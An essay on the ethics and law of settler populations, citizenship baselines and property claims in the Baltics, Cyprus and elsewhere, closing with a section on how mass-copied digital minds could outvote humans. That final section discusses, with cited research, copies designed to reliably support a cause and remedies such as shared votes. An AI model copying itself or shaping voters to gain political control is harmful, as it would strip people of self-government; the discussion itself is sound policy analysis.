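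The rule depended on family history rather than ethnicity. About 80,000 members of minorities received citizenship because their families had been citizens before the war, while ethnic Estonians who had arrived from elsewhere in the Soviet Union after 1940 had to apply, though the law excused them from the language test until 1995. But the rule's political effect was plainly ethnic. Many people who had voted in the independence referendum of March 1991 could not vote in the constitutional referendum of 1992, and the number of eligible voters fell from 1,144,309 to 689,319. Every member of the parliament elected that autumn was an ethnic Estonian.

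Latvia used the same approach, with 17 June 1940 as its date. In 1995 it created a special status for former Soviet citizens who had no other nationality. According to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Society Integration Latvia*, these "non-citizens" have the right to live in Latvia permanently and can return at any time if they move abroad. They cannot vote, work in the civil service or hold posts directly related to national security. They have never been able to vote in local elections, unlike non-citizens in Estonia.

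The number of people without citizenship has fallen steeply in both countries:

| | Early 1990s | Later | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, undetermined citizenship | About a third of the population (1992) | 5.7% (2018) | 4.3% |
| Latvia, non-citizens | About 715,000 people (1991) | 290,660 people, or 14.1% (2011) | 162,682 people, or 8.7% |

The latest Estonian figure comes from Statistics Estonia's *1,360,745 people*. The older Latvian figures come from Surf Wiki's *Non-citizens Latvia*, and the latest count is from BB.LV's *In Latvia, there are over 162 thousand non-citizens* (2026).

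This fall in the number of people without a citizenship overstates the success of integration. By Järve and Poleshchuk's figures, Estonia naturalised 22,773 people in 1996, 8,124 in 1997, after a harder test took effect, and 766 in 2018. The total from 1992 to September 2019 was 162,824, which can account for only about two-fifths of the fall. The rest came from people who took Russian or another nationality, emigrated or died. In 2026 Russian citizens made up 5.5 percent of Estonia's residents, more than those without any citizenship.

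Children fared better, though change came slowly. A child born in Latvia in 1992 to two non-citizens could have reached adulthood without the right to vote. Since January 2020, a baby born to two Latvian non-citizens has automatically been a Latvian citizen unless the parents choose another nationality. In Estonia, only 44 children still had undetermined citizenship in December 2025, according to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Almost no children in either country now inherit their parents' lack of citizenship.

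The European Court of Human Rights has let Latvia treat its remaining non-citizens less favourably than its citizens in some respects. In *Savickis and Others v. Latvia* (2022), the Court upheld, by ten votes to seven, a pension rule that counted years of work elsewhere in the Soviet Union for citizens but not for non-citizens. One aim it accepted was to avoid "retrospective approbation" of the occupier's immigration policy, a phrase quoted in I-CONnect's *Protection of Constitutional Identity as a Legitimate Aim*. It also gave weight to the applicants' choice not to naturalise. Verfassungsblog's *Citizenship Imposition is the New Non-Discrimination Standard* (2022) accuses the Court of blaming the victims. The criticism has some force, because a state can condemn Soviet migration policy without reducing individual pensions.

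East Timor has stricter rules on residence during foreign rule. Under its 2002 nationality law, a foreigner can naturalise after ten years of residence, but those years must fall before Indonesia's invasion in December 1975 or after independence in May 2002. But the constitution lets people born in the territory to foreign parents become citizens by declaration once they are over seventeen. It also reserves land ownership for citizens, so an Indonesian settler could stay in the country but be unable to own a farm there.

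The plan that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan presented in 2004 to reunite Cyprus as a federation would have limited how many Turkish settlers could become citizens. The Turkish Cypriot side could list up to 45,000 people, including spouses and children, with priority for those who had grown up on the island and then for those who had lived there longest. People who had married Cypriots could qualify separately, and some of the others could apply to stay as foreign residents or receive money to help them move back to Turkey. Kontorovich wrote in 2009 that the plan would have let all the Turkish settlers and troops stay, but it capped the number of settlers and would have cut the troops in stages to 650. An estimated 115,000 settlers were on the island at the time, and the plan would still have let a large share of them remain. Settlers with Turkish Cypriot citizenship could vote in the referendum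 on the plan, which angered many Greek Cypriots. About 65 percent of voters in the north approved the plan, and 76 percent in the south rejected it.

If a Palestinian state ever takes over territory where settlers remain, it will face the same choice. In *Will settlers become illegal residents of Palestine?*, Edelson quotes Yaffa Zilbershatz, then dean of law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who argued that the settlers would be a minority whom the new state could not expel and would have to offer citizenship. The Baltic cases suggest her argument goes too far. Estonia and Latvia withheld automatic citizenship from hundreds of thousands of people and kept that policy, although international organisations pressed them to make naturalisation easier.

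### Who owns the house?

Property creates a more direct conflict, because the original owner and the present occupant cannot both live in the same house. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Takis Demopoulos and Others v Turkey* (2010). The applicants were Greek Cypriots with claims to property in northern Cyprus, which they or their families had left during the Turkish invasion of 1974. The Turkish Cypriot authorities had set up a commission that could return property, exchange it or pay for it. By the time of the decision, the commission had concluded 85 cases, mostly with money, and had returned property to four owners. The applicants called the commission a sham. They wanted restitution unless it was materially impossible, the standard the ICJ later applied to Israel.

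The judges rejected that standard. They confirmed that the Greek Cypriots had not lost their formal ownership and that a military occupation cannot transfer title to the invader. But about 35 years had passed. Many properties had changed hands, and some of the people claiming them had never seen them. The judges wrote that it would be "arbitrary and injudicious" to require Turkey to return every property regardless of who now lived there. They refused to order the eviction of "potentially large numbers of men, women and children", and repeated a principle from earlier cases about communist confiscations that redress for old injuries should not create "disproportionate new wrongs". The applicants therefore had to try the commission first or wait for a political settlement.

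Many of the houses had gone to Turkish Cypriots who had fled from the south, and evicting them would have displaced them again. The decision did not distinguish between these families and settlers from Turkey, who had a weaker claim to Greek Cypriot houses.

One applicant owned nothing in the north but said that her father's apartment, where she had lived until she was two, was still her home. The judges held that a home requires "concrete and persisting links" with a place, and that family roots are not enough. Because she had spent almost her whole life elsewhere, they found no present interference with her right to a home. Under this reasoning, the claim of the family living in the apartment grows stronger over time, while that of the family who used to live there weakens. Yet the applicant's links had faded partly because Turkish forces had kept Greek Cypriots from returning, which was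 the conduct she was complaining about.

### Does the violator gain from delay?

Across these cases, settlers' individual claims grow stronger the longer they stay. The Annan plan ranked settlers by length of residence, and Israel's compensation law paid more to Gaza families who had lived there longer. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued more generally that changed circumstances can supersede a historic injustice. The number of settlers also matters. A government can cancel a settlement before anyone moves in by refusing a building permit. Ten years later it has to find new jobs and schools for the residents, and after forty years it may have to move grandparents and adults who have never lived anywhere else.

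Delay therefore helps the state that broke the rule. The applicants in *Demopoulos* objected that their opponents' reading would let Turkey benefit from its own illegality. The European Court of Human Rights answered that property can be valued in money, so proper compensation generally leaves no unfair balance between the parties. This answer is reasonable for a field or a rental flat, but less convincing for a village whose inhabitants wanted to go on living together. Compensation also leaves the change in the territory's population in place, and a government that wants the territory badly enough may be willing to pay it.

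Compensation can deter settlement only if the amount is high and the state pays it. In 2010 the judges saw no proof that the commission's awards were unreasonable, although the Cypriot government argued that claimants were getting only 2 to 6 percent of what they were due. But in 2017 they found in another case that the commission had been too slow in handling a Greek Cypriot woman's claim. Compensation also doesn't settle who is responsible for the settlers. If Turkey compensates the owner of a house, it has still done nothing for a Turkish family that moved in at its invitation and might one day have to leave.

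Limits on political rights address the gain to the state more directly. Estonia let the settlers stay but excluded most of them from the votes on its constitution and first parliament. This denied Moscow an electorate that could have kept Estonia in its sphere of influence, without forcing anyone from their home. But hundreds of thousands of people lost their national vote because of a policy they had not made. Such an exclusion is easier to justify if it is brief and people can realistically end it by naturalising. Estonia's was harder to justify because many older factory workers could not pass the language test.

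The exclusion can also grow after the original emergency has passed. Since the 1990s, non-citizens' right to vote in local elections had softened the effect of Estonia's citizenship law. In March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Estonian parliament amended the constitution to remove this right from Russian and Belarusian citizens at once, and from people without any citizenship after that October's local elections. The change reflects the fear Ronen describes, that a former ruler will use its settlers to influence the country. A pensioner who moved to Tallinn in 1965 and never took another citizenship will be unable to vote in the next local elections, due in 2029, unless they naturalise first.

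## Is changing a population's makeup wrong in itself?

Real settlement programmes usually involve other wrongs, such as evictions or confiscated land. Testing whether the change in makeup is wrong in itself requires a case without them. Suppose a province has 100,000 people, 70,000 of whom belong to a group with its own language and a long history there. The national government expects this majority to vote for independence one day. It offers citizens from elsewhere a grant to move to the province, and over fifteen years 80,000 accept. They buy their land from willing sellers. Nobody loses a house, a job or the vote, but the former majority is now 39 percent of the population.

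If the province were occupied territory, the law would forbid the programme. The main purpose of that ban seems to be to keep the territory's status open. But Sharvit Baruch's doubt about the war crime applies here too, because it isn't obvious who in the province has a complaint.

Guillery (2023), in *Separating the Wrong of Settlement from the Right to Exclude*, asks whether settlement can be wrong apart from the killing, theft and conquest that usually came with it. Guillery thinks we may miss something if we answer no simply because those crimes are enough to condemn the colonial record, and gives the example of Hawaii. By 1890 settlers made up 55 percent of its population, eight years before the United States annexed it and after relatively little direct violence. (Many of these "settlers" were plantation workers from China and Japan.) The Hawaiian scholar Haunani-Kay Trask nevertheless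 described the century after Captain Cook's arrival as one in which her people lost their religion, chiefly government and lands.

### Changing who decides

The most familiar argument against the programme starts from the claim that the province's people are entitled to decide its political status. But a right to self-determination does not include a right to any particular land. As Guillery points out, a book club or a church can run its own affairs without controlling territory. If the old majority could govern itself equally well elsewhere, self-determination alone does not explain why it should decide this province's future.

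The argument also requires that the programme took the decision away from the old majority. In one sense it didn't, because every member of that majority can still vote and will lose only as minorities do in every election. But the government expected to lose and changed the electorate in order to win. In a close parallel from company law, the Privy Council in London, hearing an Australian appeal in 1974, set aside a company's issue of new shares because the directors' main purpose was to turn a majority of shareholders into a minority. The old shareholders had kept all their shares but lost control of the company, and the directors had no right to decide who should control it.

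Unlike new shares, newcomers have to live under the result. After ten or twenty years in the province, they have a serious claim to a say in its laws. A baseline date can partly deal with this by excluding them from a vote on independence but not from ordinary elections. It would work only partly because a province where 110,000 of 180,000 residents oppose independence would be very hard to lead to independence, whoever was allowed to vote. If it worked fully, the wrong would lie in counting the newcomers in the independence vote, and their arrival would be harmless.

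This argument depends heavily on purpose. If the same 80,000 people had come to work in a new mine, the old majority would have lost just as much control, but nobody would have intended that loss.

### A settled life in one place

A different argument starts from the way people build their homes, friendships, work and worship around a place. They cannot take most of this with them if they have to leave. Stilz (2017), in *Settlement, expulsion, and return*, argues that settling in an inhabited country is wrong if the newcomers intend to colonise the inhabitants against their will. She argues that it is also wrong if it would severely harm the inhabitants' practices and the newcomers have an adequate territory elsewhere and no urgent need to move. Both conditions rest on what she calls an occupancy right, which she described in a Carnegie Council interview as a right to live somewhere permanently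 and to carry on one's working, social and cultural life there.

The clearest example is the American Plains, where white settlers ended the hunting by driving away the buffalo, without having to expel the hunters. The imaginary province is a less clear case. The newcomers have the rest of the country to live in and moved for a grant, so they had no urgent need. But if the old majority consists mostly of townspeople whose lives go on much as before, it is hard to find severe harm. Stilz's condition about intent is also hard to apply, because it refers to the newcomers' intentions. The government means to colonise the province, but most of the families want a cheaper house. To cover this case, one would have to apply the condition to the government that pays them.

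Guillery doubts that plans can support a claim to land. Several people's plans may involve the same valley, and he sees no obvious reason why whoever got there first should prevail over someone whose plans depend on it more. *Occupancy rights*, a paper on Stilz's book *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), objects that the occupancy right she defends mainly protects settled groups and peoples who move in predictable patterns, and leaves out people whose lives are not tied to a place.

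According to Guillery, Stilz holds that a self-governing people has the authority to set its own immigration policy and that outsiders should generally respect its decisions, but that a decision to keep out harmless migrants would still be unjust.

Guillery himself proposes something weaker, a limited right against social change that is large, broad and rapid. The right does not apply if the people causing the change have an equally weighty interest at stake. His reason is that people rely on familiar practices to get through life, from how to greet a stranger to how to get a piece of land. If too many of these practices disappear at once, people no longer know how to do things, and sometimes cannot even find their way around. Because this is a right to stability rather than control, people can have it without owning the province.

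On this view, much depends on how the newcomers behave. If the 80,000 learn the local language and adopt local customs, the old inhabitants have no complaint, even though their share of the population has fallen just as far. There may also be no wrong if the same number arrive over sixty years. If they are refugees who would otherwise die, the old majority gets no priority from having been there first. Guillery admits that his historical evidence is thin in places. For example, he thinks the division of Hawaii's land into private property in the mid-nineteenth century disoriented ordinary Hawaiians, but most surviving records come from chiefs and settlers.

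The right he proposes explains what was bad about some settlement, but it leaves out what seems most objectionable about the province, the government's attempt to outvote the inhabitants. A gold rush could disorient them just as badly without any such attempt.

### Language, culture and the majority's own borders

Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that a state can strip a national minority of power without violating any member's individual rights. He defines a national minority as a group that had its own institutions, language and territory before a larger state absorbed it. The state's methods include settlement, redrawing internal borders and imposing an official language. He quotes John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, who said that the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, must be kept down until they were "swamped by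 the influx of settlers".

Kymlicka argues that individual rights can even make things worse. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics defended their settlement there by citing the right to move freely within the Soviet Union. (Kymlicka attributes that right to the UN Charter, but it is in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.) According to the Wilson Center's *The Internationalization of Minority Rights in Poscommunist Europe*, the main treaty clause on minorities, Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not stop a state from encouraging the dominant group to settle in a minority's homeland.

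Kymlicka's case rests partly on the claim that people have a strong interest in living and working in their own language, which few would deny. He adds that a language lasts over generations only where its speakers are a majority in some territory and people need it to do well in life. This could justify protecting the old majority's share of the province's population, but a language can gain speakers among people of any descent. Quebec requires most immigrants to send their children to French-language schools. If the newcomers' children went to school in the local language, that language might end up with more speakers than before. Several of Kymlicka's remedies would encourage newcomers to learn the local language, such as courts and schools that use only that language. Others, including reserved land and long waiting periods before migrants can vote locally, are meant to reduce the number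 who come.

Kymlicka also accuses majorities of hypocrisy. He says Western countries restrict immigration because they don't want newcomers to overwhelm their own society, but call it illiberal when a minority inside the country wants the same protection. He concedes that a supporter of open borders can consistently reject both demands, though he thinks very few people hold that view. Even if the charge is fair, it shows only that the two cases deserve the same treatment. A country could treat them alike by letting minorities keep people out or by admitting more immigrants.

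Writers also disagree about what the protection is for. Kymlicka's wider theory treats a national culture as fairly distinct, offering its members a way of life across work, school, religion and leisure. Critics reply that practices overlap and mix, and that neighbours rarely share exactly the same ones. In Guillery's words, people need "stable culture, not *a* stable culture". If he is right, the aim of protecting a culture does not settle exactly who belongs to it, or therefore exactly what share of the population to defend.

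### Invasion as a structure

Kymlicka's complaint is about policies that a government could stop. The historian Patrick Wolfe thought the problem was more fundamental in some societies. His *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) distinguishes settler colonialism from genocide but connects the two. It argues that colonisers who want labour need the native population, while those who come to stay and want the land have a reason to make the natives disappear *as natives*, whether by killing, moving or absorbing them. Kauanui (2016), in *A Structure, Not an Event*, quotes Wolfe's best-known line, "invasion is a structure not an event", and his conclusion that settler colonialism is "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal".

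Wolfe meant that the taking of land continues through ordinary institutions long after the settlers arrive. He developed the idea in response to the Australian High Court's 1992 decision in the *Mabo* case and the law that followed, which recognised Aboriginal land title only for people who could prove a continuous presence on their land. Wolfe saw this as binding Aboriginal people more tightly into the settlers' system. The people whom earlier governments had driven furthest from their land would have the most trouble proving their claim.

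Applied to the province, the argument would be that the grants are one stage in replacing the existing society and that the replacement continues after the last grant, so it is a mistake to judge each peaceful house purchase by itself.

A serious objection to the claim that settlement tends towards replacement is that the supporting cases were largely chosen by their outcome. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, shows that the scholars who founded the field mostly counted a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became the majority and gained independence. French Algeria therefore hardly matters to the theory, and Wolfe called South Africa a colony with settlers, not a settler colony. Schayegh also found that 84 percent of the articles in the field's main journal from 2011 to 2021 covered just five countries: Israel/Palestine, the United States, Canada, Australia and New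 Zealand.

Another objection concerns who counts as a settler. Wolfe put everyone who was not Indigenous on the settlers' side, including enslaved Africans, because their presence was part of the dispossession regardless of what they wanted. Veracini (2017), in *Decolonizing Settler Colonialism*, calls Wolfe's line one of the field's founding statements, but Veracini divided such societies into settlers, Indigenous peoples and others from outside. Wolfe's division may help explain who ended up with the land, but it is a poor guide to blame because it puts an enslaved person in the same group as a land speculator.

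Historians have also found the theory too static. Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker prefer to call settler colonialism "a process, not a structure or an event", which allows for turning points and failed settler projects. In *Imperialism and White Settler Colonialism in Marxist Theory*, Foster complains that some accounts treat settler colonialism as "its own complete explanation", cut off from the wider history of imperialism. Kauanui defends Wolfe but criticises the many scholars who cite his phrase and then ignore the Indigenous peoples who are still present.

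Wolfe's thesis describes how certain societies work, so it cannot be used to condemn the programme in the province without a moral premise. We still need a reason why replacing a society without force is wrong, and that reason will have to come from self-determination, settled life or culture. Wolfe does add a reason to look at the whole sequence. But if the structure survives every reform, as he seems to have thought *Mabo* showed, it is hard to say what would end the wrong.

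### The case for letting populations change

Each of the 80,000 newcomers had a reason to move and, in most countries, a right to do so. Stopping them would mean, for example, forbidding a nurse to buy a house from a willing seller because too many people like her had already bought one. Guillery agrees that one person's arrival will almost never disrupt anyone's life. At most, it is wrong to join a large movement knowing what effect it will have.

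This is a strong defence of the nurse but not of the government, because a right to move is not a right to be paid for moving. The government could end the grants without restricting anybody. Governments sometimes pay people to move for good reasons, such as getting doctors into remote districts, so the objection to the grants in the province has to be about their purpose or scale.

The worry about ethnic exclusion is more serious. To protect a group's share of the population, officials have to decide who belongs to the group, including whether the children of mixed marriages do, and then treat people differently on that basis. The United States did something like this in 1924, when Congress limited immigration from each country according to how many of its natives had been living in the United States in 1890. Congress chose 1890 as the baseline date because most Italians, Poles and Russian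 Jews had arrived later, and the law sharply reduced immigration from those groups, as its supporters had hoped.

Kymlicka could answer that white Protestant Americans, unlike the Métis, controlled a powerful state and were in no danger of being overrun. That difference is real, but it doesn't remove the problem. The province's old majority is a minority in the country, yet the 30,000 other people it outnumbers in the province may need protection from it. Kymlicka accepts that a minority's leaders can oppress people too, and wants human rights enforced against those leaders.

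Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, is sceptical about claims based on who was where first, and remarks that "we are all the descendants of settlers". This does little to justify the programme, just as the fact that everyone dies does not justify killing. It is a stronger objection to the idea that 70 percent is the province's proper proportion, since that figure itself resulted from earlier migrations and perhaps conquests.

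Waldron does take safety very seriously as a reason for wanting a majority. Some peoples want their own state so that they can live within a shared culture. Jews, he writes, have also lived among others and come close to destruction, and if any people has a right to do what is needed for a secure homeland, they do. He leaves open whether this could justify refusing Palestinian refugees a return that would reduce Israel's Jewish majority. If it could, the size of the majority would matter only as far as safety depended on it.

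### Waldron's waterholes

Waldron's better-known argument is about what happens after an unjust settlement. His ancestors settled in New Zealand's South Island, most of which the British Crown had bought from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu. The Crown paid a little over £14,750 for some 34 million acres and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron does not dispute the official finding that this was unconscionable, but he asks whether the resulting distribution of land is still unjust.

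Waldron imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group, out of greed, forces its way in and shares its neighbours' water, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole. The neighbours would have to share with the intruders even if the invasion had never happened, so justice now requires the sharing that was unjust before the drought. Waldron calls this supersession.

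In a harder version, the intruders could have walked to another water source if they had stayed at home, but from where they now live their infants would die on the way. The invasion put the children in this danger, but they still have a claim to the water because they did nothing wrong. Population change can therefore be one of the circumstances that supersede an injustice. New Zealand has about twenty times as many people as it had in 1840, and most of those with European ancestors have nowhere else to go.

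The obvious objection is that this rewards anyone who can hold on for long enough. Waldron replies that an injustice under way should be stopped and reversed, and that the prospect of supersession is no reason to wait. If anything it makes stopping more urgent. Nor does the mere passage of time supersede anything. He doubts that Israel's West Bank settlements qualify, because the settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would have to take them back. (Stilz is firmer about recent cases. She presumes that the first generation of wrongful settlers should go back, and extends this to later generations only in some cases.)

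But once circumstances really have changed, he thinks it would be wrong to deny people what they are now due in order to deter others, much as it would be wrong to hang an innocent man. This argument protects the infants at the waterhole, but other states can still make the government that sent their parents pay compensation.

Several writers dispute how widely the argument applies. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, concludes that Waldron shows only that an unjust distribution of property *can* become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that Australia's history meets them. The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson objects that wrongs against Indigenous people are still going on (*Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"*, an abstract on the blog Turtle Talk, 2011). *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) argues, against Waldron's thesis, that redress is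 possible. Waldron himself allows that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due.

The waterhole example is also limited, because thirst gives the intruders' children a claim to drink but doesn't obviously give them a vote on whether their group should rule the plain. In the province, supersession might one day secure the newcomers' right to stay and to share land and services fairly. It could not show that the programme was acceptable, because there must have been an injustice for circumstances to supersede.

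### Can the new population approve the change?

Suppose that in the sixteenth year the government holds a referendum on whether the settlement programme was right, and every resident votes. The old majority's 70,000 members vote no and everyone else votes yes, so the programme wins by 110,000 to 70,000, with 61 percent of the vote. Before the newcomers arrived, it would have lost by 70,000 to 30,000.

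Neither result shows which electorate was the right one. A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in it, and a vote on that question would raise the same difficulty. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. According to Arrhenius, hardly anyone had written about it before Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan did in the 1980s.

A common proposal is to give a vote to everyone the decision affects. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, pointed out that this is circular too, since who is affected depends on what the voters decide. He concluded that anyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. On that reading, people elsewhere who might want a grant should have had a vote before any of them moved, and the programme could have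 won the vote at the start.

Critics reply that democracy needs more than a fair count of interests. Citizens also need equal standing and enough trust in one another to accept defeat, which is difficult if the electorate includes everyone in the world or changes with every question. This argument favours a stable membership, so it gives the old electorate some support. That support weakens as the newcomers settle, because after forty years the stable electorate is the larger one that includes them.

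One can reject the referendum without solving the boundary problem. The government should not be able to choose the voters to get the result it wants, whoever ought to decide the province's future. It recruited most of the people who voted yes, so the result reflects its success in recruiting them.

Approval by later generations faces another difficulty, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had met later or conceived in a different month, somebody else would have been born. A policy that moves thousands of people changes who meets whom, and after a few generations most of those alive would never have existed without it. Parfit's example is a country that uses up its natural resources and leaves its descendants much poorer. If their lives are still worth living, they can't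 say the policy made them worse off, since they would not have been born under a more careful one. Yet the policy still seems wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

A woman whose parents met in one of the province's new towns owes her existence to the programme, and may well be glad that it happened. Parfit describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was fourteen when he was born, and he thought his life well worth living. The politician could be right about teenage pregnancy even if the man was right about his life. Likewise, the programme could be wrong even if the woman is right to be glad she was born. Her gladness is a particularly poor test of the programme because almost any policy would pass it. She would have just as much reason to be glad she was born if the programme had begun with a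 massacre.

The problem also affects the old majority. A young member of that group, born thirty years after the first grants, probably would not have existed without them, so she can't easily complain that the programme made her worse off. She can still object to anything the government has done since her birth, such as closing the last school that taught in her language. The 70,000 people who already lived there when the programme began can complain that it made them worse off.

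One might instead say that the victim is the people as a whole, which existed before the programme and has outlived its first members. This fits the legal concept of a people and would allow the complaint to pass from one generation to the next. But it requires believing that a group can lose something even when none of its living members is worse off than they would have been. Parfit looked for a different solution, in which an act can be wrong because its outcome is worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. That would require comparing the province with and without the newcomers, whose lives would also count.

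The vote of 110,000 to 70,000 still matters for what happens next, because all of these people live in the province and no government could decently ignore most of them. But the vote can't justify having brought the newcomers there. Only the people who already lived there could have permitted that, and only if they were free to refuse. If the old majority later accepts the newcomers, as Kanak leaders did in New Caledonia in 1983, it can give up some of its claims against them, but this doesn't make the original policy right.

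### Imposed change or any change?

A rule against imposed change is very different from a rule that freezes a population's makeup, and the two give different results in two variations on the province example. In the first, the same 80,000 people come for a mining boom, without any grant or plan. In the second, nobody moves, and the old majority falls to 39 percent over several generations because other families have more children.

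| Basis of the objection | Grants meant to change a vote | Mining boom | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Settled life (Stilz) | Wrong if meant to colonise, or if local practices suffer severely | Wrong only if practices suffer severely and the newcomers had no urgent need to come | Not wrong |
| Social stability (Guillery) | Wrong if the change is large, broad and rapid, and no equally weighty interest requires it | The same | Rarely wrong, because births are slow |
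| Language and culture (Kymlicka) | Wrong | A reason to require newcomers to use the local language | A reason to support the language |
| A right to a fixed share | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the principle in the last row would freeze the population's makeup, and none of these philosophers defends it. It assumes either that a group's share of the population has value apart from any loss to its members, or that the group owns the province much as a family owns a house. The philosopher Margaret Moore comes closest to the ownership view, since she would let a group with a legitimate claim to its territory exclude outsiders largely at its own discretion. But that right covers only who comes in, and a government that wanted to keep a group's share constant would also have to interfere with who has children.

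The other arguments support a ban on what the government did in the province, though for different reasons. On the self-determination argument, it is wrong to try to choose the voters, even if life in the province hardly changes. Stilz and Guillery would also restrict some unplanned settlement, but only where it does serious damage, and a group's falling share is not damage in itself. A ban aimed at governments would still let the nurse buy her house. It would not protect a small language from the mining boom, so Kymlicka's minorities would still need rules about schools and courts.

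## How could AI change who exists?

The government of the imaginary province took fifteen years to bring in 80,000 newcomers, and it paid each of them a grant. The owner of a future AI system could copy it much more quickly and cheaply. If the system had claims of its own, and every copy had the same claims as the original, whoever made the most copies could decide whose claims prevailed. Writers on the subject call an AI system with claims of its own a digital mind, though they disagree about whether it has to be conscious or only has to seem enough like a person that people take its interests seriously.

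No AI system has a vote anywhere, and nobody has settled whether any AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. AI might also affect how many humans are born, though *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does not list falling birth rates among the ways humanity could end.

### Copies and votes

The worry is older than today's chatbots. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers what should become of "one person, one vote" if people could be copied repeatedly. It was about "ems", human minds running as software, which the economist Robin Hanson had written about.

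Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how copying digital minds could change a population. Humans take nine months to gestate and many years to grow up, but a copy of a mature digital mind is mature from the start. As long as the copies' work pays for the computers they run on, their owners can keep adding more. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen within part of one lifetime. Under ordinary democratic principles, the resulting digital majority would be entitled to control the government, including welfare payments and property law.

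*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that digital beings with real moral standing should have political representation. But it points out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 members each, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. If neither runs out of hardware, after a year the first group has 4,096,000 members and the second has 64,000. The first group then has 98 percent of the vote, although its members' interests are no more important than they were at the start.

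Copies would also be more reliable voters than settlers, because a developer could shape what a mind wants before copying it. In the earlier example of 100,000 voters split 60 to 40, 20,001 loyal copies would give the smaller side a majority. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds.

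Even if digital minds could not vote, giving them the same right to a basic income as humans would soon exhaust the money or push the payment below what a human needs to live on. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, that would be a strong argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single digital mind might have a stronger claim than any person, or a great many might have stronger claims in total. The distinction is a good one, but the voting problem requires only the second possibility, because enough copies would outvote humans even if each mattered no more than a human does.

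Shulman and Bostrom assess remedies by asking what humans would accept for themselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put down a deposit for the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop the rich from winning elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making each creator share a single vote with all their copies. They argue that limits that would be fair to humans with these abilities may also be fair to digital minds.

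If a person and their copies share one vote, there is no political reason to copy, since someone with 999 copies still controls only one vote. Sharing also seems fair at first, when all the copies think alike. Ten years later they may have different jobs, memories and opinions, yet each has a thousandth of a vote because of somebody else's decision. Similarly, a settler's child may be shut out of a referendum because of where a government sent the parents. Bostrom and Shulman accept a similar drawback when they suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies mass-produced illegally, even if those copies have the same moral status as other minds.

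Regulating creation looks better in this respect, because nobody has to live with a reduced vote. But Bostrom and Shulman say that society would have to monitor privately owned computers so that the authorities know what is running on them.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to preserve institutions protecting both humans and themselves. This might work, but it would itself be demographic engineering, and the outcome would depend on who designed the majority.

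The copies' own approval could not justify making them either. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. The woman whose parents met in one of the province's new towns was glad to exist, but her gladness was little evidence for or against the settlement programme. The copies' approval could be even weaker evidence, because a developer could design it into every copy, whereas nobody had designed her to be glad. Bostrom and Shulman partly recognise this problem, since they advise against making minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

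### How many, and how soon?

The most detailed estimate of the number of digital minds comes from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but its 95 percent confidence interval spans several orders of magnitude.

These figures depend heavily on which systems are included. Shiller counts a system, conscious or not, if it shows enough of five outward traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. In some of the analysis, Shiller also weights systems by how strongly they show these traits. Each trait scores from 1 to 3, and the weight is the square of the total divided by 225, so a perfect score of 15 gives a weight of 1. An AI companion of the kind Shiller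 expects scores 14, for a weight of 0.87. A system with the lowest score on every trait still gets 0.11, so nine such systems would count about as much as one with a perfect score.

Shiller reached the totals in two ways. One was to guess how many people would want digital minds for each of several uses, such as AI friends, secretaries, therapists and characters in computer games. The other was to project the world's supply of AI chips and assume that 0.01 percent of it runs digital minds in a moderate scenario and 0.1 percent in an optimistic one, which also assumes faster growth in computing. Both scenarios base the computing power needed for each mind on Llama 2 7B, a small language model released in 2023. Nobody knows whether a digital mind would need so little. If it needed a hundred times as much, the same chips would support a hundredth as many minds.

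Shiller thinks demand will limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. In the middle scenarios, most digital minds are consumer products, and their number is loosely tied to the number of human customers. The very high totals come from less likely scenarios with huge numbers of AI office workers or simulated people, where that limit doesn't apply.

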